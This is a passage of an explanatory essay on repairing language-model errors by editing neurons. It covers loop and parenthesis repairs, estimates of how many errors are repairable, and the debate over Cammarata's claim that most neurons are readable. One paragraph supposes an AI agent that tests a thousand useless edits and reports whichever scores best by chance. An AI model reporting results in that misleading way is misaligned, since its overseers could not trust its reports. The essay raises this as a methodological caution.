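They tested the final edits with new random seeds on four reworded prompts and two new ones, which asked for the US states and the chemical elements. Across all four models, loops fell from 46 to 12 in 384 answers, mostly because of improvements in E4B and the 31-billion-parameter model. For comparison, they made five random edits to each model, each changing the same number of parts in the same layers as the chosen edit. The chosen edits clearly beat the random ones in E4B, but not in the mixture-of-experts model or in E2B when it reasoned before answering. Benchmarks of instruction following, truthfulness, science questions and school mathematics showed no statistically detectable loss.

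The tracing was less reliable than the repair. Lazaridis and colleagues recorded six more looping runs for each model, and the layer that stood out was never the one that had guided the original edit. For E4B, neuron rankings from different runs of the same prompt had an average correlation of only 0.056. In E2B, layers 13 to 15 supported the repeated token most strongly, but the edits that worked were in layers 10 and 12. The team therefore uses attribution only to suggest candidates for editing. When they allowed longer answers, the remaining failures in the two larger models became endless attempts to correct a fact that the model couldn't recall.

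### What the successful repairs share

In every case where a change corrected many answers, there was some sign beforehand that the model could do better. The cases differ in what a researcher must supply for each new question.

| Error | Sign of an existing ability | Needed for each new question |
|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced parentheses | One head outperforms the whole model | Nothing |
| Two facts, back-patching | The model knows both facts separately | The right pair of layers, found by trial |
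| Two facts, edited weights | The model knows both facts separately | The intermediate fact, unless an earlier edit covers it |
| Failed sums | A run in another format recovers the answer | A matching donor run |
| Repetition loops | The list is mostly right before the loop starts | Nothing |

Only the repairs of parentheses and loops can be made once and left in place, like a software fix. In both, the researchers chose what to change by its effect on the output, not by what the neurons seemed to be about. They measured that effect on practice questions separate from the final test. The repair of "berry" and Transluce's repair of the decimal error relied on neuron descriptions.

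The decimal repair worked by suppression, but several others did not. The repair of parentheses strengthened parts that already worked, and the repairs of sums and two-fact questions added activations missing from the failing run. Even for loops, the best edit in one model reversed one neuron's sign and strengthened another.

The successful repairs also didn't require finding a unique source of the error. Interventions on separate sets of heads fixed the same parentheses errors in Pythia, and an edit stopped loops in E4B even though repeated tracing pointed to other layers. A successful repair is therefore weak evidence that researchers have found the cause.

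## How many errors can be repaired this way

The argument for repair depends on many errors resembling the decimal comparison. The successful repairs don't show that they do, because researchers chose which errors to work on and probably favoured promising ones. A direct test would be to try to repair every error in a random sample of a model's errors and count the successes. No published study seems to have done this, so any estimate has to start from the conditions an error must meet to be repaired this way.

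### Four conditions

The conditions for this kind of repair come from the first four premises of the argument. The model must have the needed ability, the cause of the error must lie in a few parts of the model, researchers must be able to find those parts, and the repair must hold without causing harm.

Let *p*₁ be the share of errors for which the model has the ability, *p*₂ the share of those whose cause lies in few parts, and so on in that order. The repairable share is then

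*R* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄

Nobody knows these four values. The table uses invented ones, in percent, to show how they combine.

| Case | Ability present | Few parts | Parts found | Holds without harm | Repairable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every condition holds half the time | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 6.3 |
| The search never fails | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 12.5 |
| The search never fails and no repair does harm | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 25.0 |
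| Every condition holds nine times in ten | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 65.6 |
| Harmless repairs are rare | 90 | 90 | 90 | 10 | 7.3 |

If each condition has a probability of one half, only about 6% of errors are repairable. A perfect search would only double that figure, because better tools cannot give a model an ability it lacks or localize a cause that is spread across the network. A single low value is enough to keep the result low, as the last row shows.

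The conditions may be positively correlated, which would raise *R*. Suppose that 50 of 100 errors have a compact cause, and that 40 of these are among the 50 errors for which the model has the ability. The formula should then use 80% for compact causes instead of 50%, and *R* rises from 6.3% to 10%. The total also depends on what counts as one error. Transluce's 320 pairs of decimals could count as one error or as 320, and an error that users meet daily matters more than one they meet once a year.

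### What 90% and 1.7% measure

Much of the recent optimism about repair comes from a claim that most neurons are readable. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay Nick Cammarata published on 15 October 2026, estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and Cammarata does not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, earlier started the OpenAI project that used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2. In 2023, that project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

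A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. Choi and colleagues found a neuron whose activation is highest on "east coast" and lowest on passages about Puget Sound, and each of its poles has its own description.

The two figures differ in nearly everything except their subject.

| | 2023 figure | 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
| Unit | Neuron | Pole |
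| Standard | The project's most generous measure of interpretability | One main job, often with small related offshoots |
| Share | 1.7% | Roughly 90% |

Counting poles instead of neurons is enough to raise the figure. A neuron with one function when positive and an unrelated one when negative counts as two single-function poles. If 90% of poles had a single function and the two poles of a neuron were independent, only 81% of neurons would have a single function at each pole.

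GPT-2 XL, which has 307,200 neurons, allows a closer comparison. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 of them have just one main meaning. Chance variation is about four points either way, so it hardly affects the result. Since the model is the same, the whole rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools and a different standard. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi also concluded that the 1.7% and 90% figures were not directly comparable, though he considered the essay a solid contribution.

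Better tools account for some of the rise. Cammarata describes a neuron that responded mainly to the *Titanic* but also seemed to have unrelated functions. It was often detecting that the next word was "boat", which the tool didn't show because it used only earlier text. In another model, a neuron fired on "pr", on some Bengali, and on encoded web addresses that decoded to words containing "pr".

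The standard is harder to judge because it depends on what counts as one thing. The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers long cited it as proof that neurons mix unrelated concepts, but Cammarata now reads it as a detector of V shapes. He argues that neurons come to respond to related things during training, and that one neuron responded first to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself". He acknowledges that the share depends on the threshold for counting weak activations, and offers it only as a rough guide.

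Other methods give different counts. *NeuronScope* groups each neuron's behaviour into clusters by meaning, and found about five clusters per neuron in layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B before its refinement step. Some of those clusters might count as offshoots of a single function under Cammarata's standard.

### Evidence that neurons are usable

Goodfire followed the essay with *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study of the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the model's experts to zero on each run raised its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either one "mode", meaning one group of related functions, or more than one mode with nearly all the causal effect in one of them.

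Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a description of each neuron they tested, and then tested the descriptions. Given a description, a second model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When they removed a neuron and filled in activations simulated from its description, they reversed 73% of the damage they judged recoverable. Text written from the descriptions made neurons fire more strongly than anything in ten billion tokens of ordinary text.

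These results make it more likely that researchers can find a faulty part once they know what to look for. But the easiest test is the least relevant to repair, because it uses random text, which seldom resembles what a neuron responds to. Repairing the decimal error requires a description that distinguishes verse numbers from decimals. The 73% figure applies only to strong activations, where the neuron's behaviour is easiest to describe.

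The small average rise in loss could also include a large rise on a narrow class of questions. If the entire 2.9% came from one token in a hundred, and those tokens were otherwise typical, their loss would be almost four times as high. Choi and colleagues found influential neurons that were active only at lower levels, which is consistent with a small average rise over ordinary text.

Support has also come from outside Goodfire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what makes them fire. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which would let researchers compare neurons from different layers.

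One of their examples comes from the instruction-trained Llama-3.1-8B, the model in the decimal experiments. A neuron in layer 28 promotes the name "John" when the subject is the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. The two subjects are unrelated, but the neuron has the same effect on the output for both. Choi and colleagues' method gave the neuron a description that does not mention John, so a search like Transluce's for neurons that promote the name would probably miss it.

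### Agents that do the searching

The search also takes less human work now, because AI agents do much of it. Cammarata recommends running experiments "at agentic scale". Goodfire sells Silico, a tool for inspecting and adjusting models, and says its agents do much of the searching that specialists used to do by hand. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, GPT-6 Astra found useful edits to a small model's weights in at most 40 test runs.

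*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons based on their descriptions, the passages that activated them most and what they added to the output. The vectors of those neurons steered the model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, without labelled examples. This makes Transluce's procedure more credible, because Transluce chose its 500 neurons by a comparable search, though through descriptions alone. However, steering a model towards a behaviour is easier than correcting its answers, because a repair has to produce the right answer to each question.

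An agent that can test many edits quickly can find some that appear to work only by chance. Suppose it tests 1,000 useless edits on 20 decimal questions that the model answers correctly 55% of the time. If each answer is an independent draw, each edit has about a 1.9% chance of scoring 16 or more out of 20, so about 19 edits would appear to raise accuracy from 55% to at least 80%. The agent would report the best of them, and only a test on fresh questions would show that it doesn't work.

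### Errors spread over readable neurons

Even if every neuron had one function and an accurate description, many errors could remain beyond repair. Suppose one model, when asked which is larger, scores 9.11 higher than 9.8 by 2. Three neurons, accurately labeled "verses", "dates" and "software versions", each contribute 1 to the gap. Setting them to zero changes the gap to −1, and the model answers 9.8. In a second model the gap is also 2, but 300 neurons with equally accurate labels contribute 0.01 each. Setting any three of them to zero leaves a gap of 1.97. The answer changes only after more than 200 are set to zero, and the model also uses each of them on other text.

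Each neuron in the second model could respond correctly to some feature of the digits, and the error could come from their combined effect. Examining the neurons one at a time would then reveal no faulty ones.

Factual knowledge seems to follow this pattern. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. They conclude that facts are distributed but still interpretable. A wrong answer supported in the same way would be just as interpretable and as hard to remove.

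Larger models also use more neurons at once. The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied Goodfire's test to 23 open models. On each token, the test kept just enough of the most active neurons to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

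| Family | Model sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's figure of 7.8% of neurons kept left out a part of the model that is active on every token. Counting that part, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons. These counts cover everything that a model does on a token, including grammar, so they do not show how many neurons any one error involves. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 for the choice between singular and plural verbs. But they do suggest that the search has to cover more active neurons as models grow. inneratom-ai had not yet tested the 90% estimate, and called for criticism of its own figures.

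Having a single clear function can itself make a neuron unsuitable for a repair. If the neuron in InceptionV1 detects V shapes, switching it off to correct a mistake about cars would also affect the recognition of cats. A neuron for numbering in general would likewise have one function by Cammarata's standard. Related meanings make a neuron easier to describe, but repairing the decimal error requires separating them.

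Neuron labels also leave out two possible sources of error. One is the attention heads, which were the parts that mattered in Rai and colleagues' repair of parenthesis errors. The other is a missing ability. If Llama-3.1-8B has no neurons that turn the digits after a decimal point into a value, a complete catalogue of neuron labels would at best reveal their absence.

### How much of a model researchers can explain

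An OpenAI employee predicted that people might remember Cammarata's essay as a major moment in scientific history. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reported that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thought the definition of a single-meaning neuron was too loose, and several of the examples still looked polysemantic to him.

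Nanda's other objection is more relevant to repair. He worries that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does but will find it hard to guarantee that they understand all of it. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects, which could serve a quite different purpose when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Llama-3.1-8B has about 105 billion possible pairs of neurons, so nobody can check the combinations one by one. A repair that looks harmless from each neuron's label could therefore still do harm through a combination that no one examined.

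Two further critics appear in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay is little more than a hunch and does not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. His figure and Cammarata's can both be roughly right, because labelling a neuron explains little about how thousands of neurons jointly produce an answer. It is unclear how Hilton arrived at 0.01%, so the figure is better read as an indication of scale than as a measurement.

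*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku arrived at particular answers by drawing graphs of the features involved. The researchers reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those graphs captured only a fraction of the computation.

If "parts found" in the earlier table were a quarter and the other conditions one half each, the repairable share would be about 3%. The quarter is only a loose match, because the Anthropic team wanted to explain answers, and a repair can work without a good explanation. Lazaridis and colleagues, for example, stopped many repetition loops although their tracing kept pointing to different layers. Explaining one prompt also does not guarantee an edit that works on a whole class of prompts.

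Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives another reason for caution in its account of feature maps, which raised similar hopes in 2023. Different teams mapped the same model and reported different results. Features that had seemed crisp turned out to be vague on closer inspection, and one thought to mean "God" might activate on any awe-inspiring text. Attempts to use the maps for practical tasks such as detecting lies generally did no better than simpler methods. Neurons avoid part of this problem, since all teams studying a model study the same neurons, but vague labels are a problem for neurons too.

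Leonard Bereska, co-author of a review of the field, has said that tools like Silico are "adding precision to the alchemy". His criticism applies well to the repairs researchers have made so far. Lazaridis and colleagues, for example, tried candidate edits and kept the ones that worked. This is a legitimate way to improve a model, but repairing one error this way gives little information about whether the next can be repaired.

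Selective publication makes the success rate look higher than it is. Suppose researchers attempt 100 repairs and six work. If all six successes are published but only about one in ten failures is, readers would find 15 studies, six of them successful, and might conclude that 40% of errors are repairable when the true share is 6%. Selection also happens within studies. Biran and colleagues counted a question as corrected if any choice of layers worked, and Rai and colleagues started with a task on which one attention head already did better than the whole model.

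### The decimal error in newer models

The number of errors worth repairing also depends on how many disappear by other means. The decimal error seems to be fading, since four newer models in Opper's panel all chose 9.9 over 9.11. This is weak evidence, because the panel used a single famous question that has been on the web since July 2024, and the training text of newer models may well include it and its answer. New pairs of numbers, presented both as decimals and as software versions, would be a fairer test. Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistake about software versions suggests that some models may have replaced the decimal error with its opposite.

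Developers rarely publish what removed a particular mistake. Three remedies could each have done it, and they work differently.

Yuchi and colleagues removed about four-fifths of errors on numbers in mixed notation by fine-tuning, which changes the weights. It should be easy to train models to compare decimals as well.

Step-by-step reasoning changes the text from which the model answers, but not its weights. If the model writes 9.8 as 9.80 before comparing it with 9.11, both numbers have two digits after the point. The model can then answer correctly while still using the faulty whole-number rule, because 80 is greater than 11. This fails when the model writes out the wrong rule, as Qwen2.5-7B did.

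A model can use a tool instead of comparing the numbers itself. One line of code that compares 9.8 with 9.11 as decimals gives the right answer every time. The model still has to decide that the question is about decimals, because the same code would put software versions 9.8 and 9.11 in the wrong order.

All three remedies work best on the errors that suit neuron-level repair. An error is a good candidate for suppression if it affects a narrow class of questions, the answers are easy to check, and the model already has the ability it needs, but these features also make the error a good candidate for correction with a few thousand training examples. If 6% of errors were repairable by suppression, and training or tools could fix four-fifths of those with as little effort, suppression would be the best remedy for little more than 1% of errors. Both figures are illustrative, but the same subtraction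 applies to any estimate.

Neuron-level repair is more promising where the alternatives are impractical or unavailable. Someone who runs Llama-3.1-8B on a small device may not be able to retrain it or wait for long written reasoning, and the decimal error stays in the published weights until someone changes them. Training examples can also be hard to write when nobody can say exactly which behaviour is wrong. The advantage is smaller for a developer who releases a new model every few months, because each release needs a new search and may no longer have the error.
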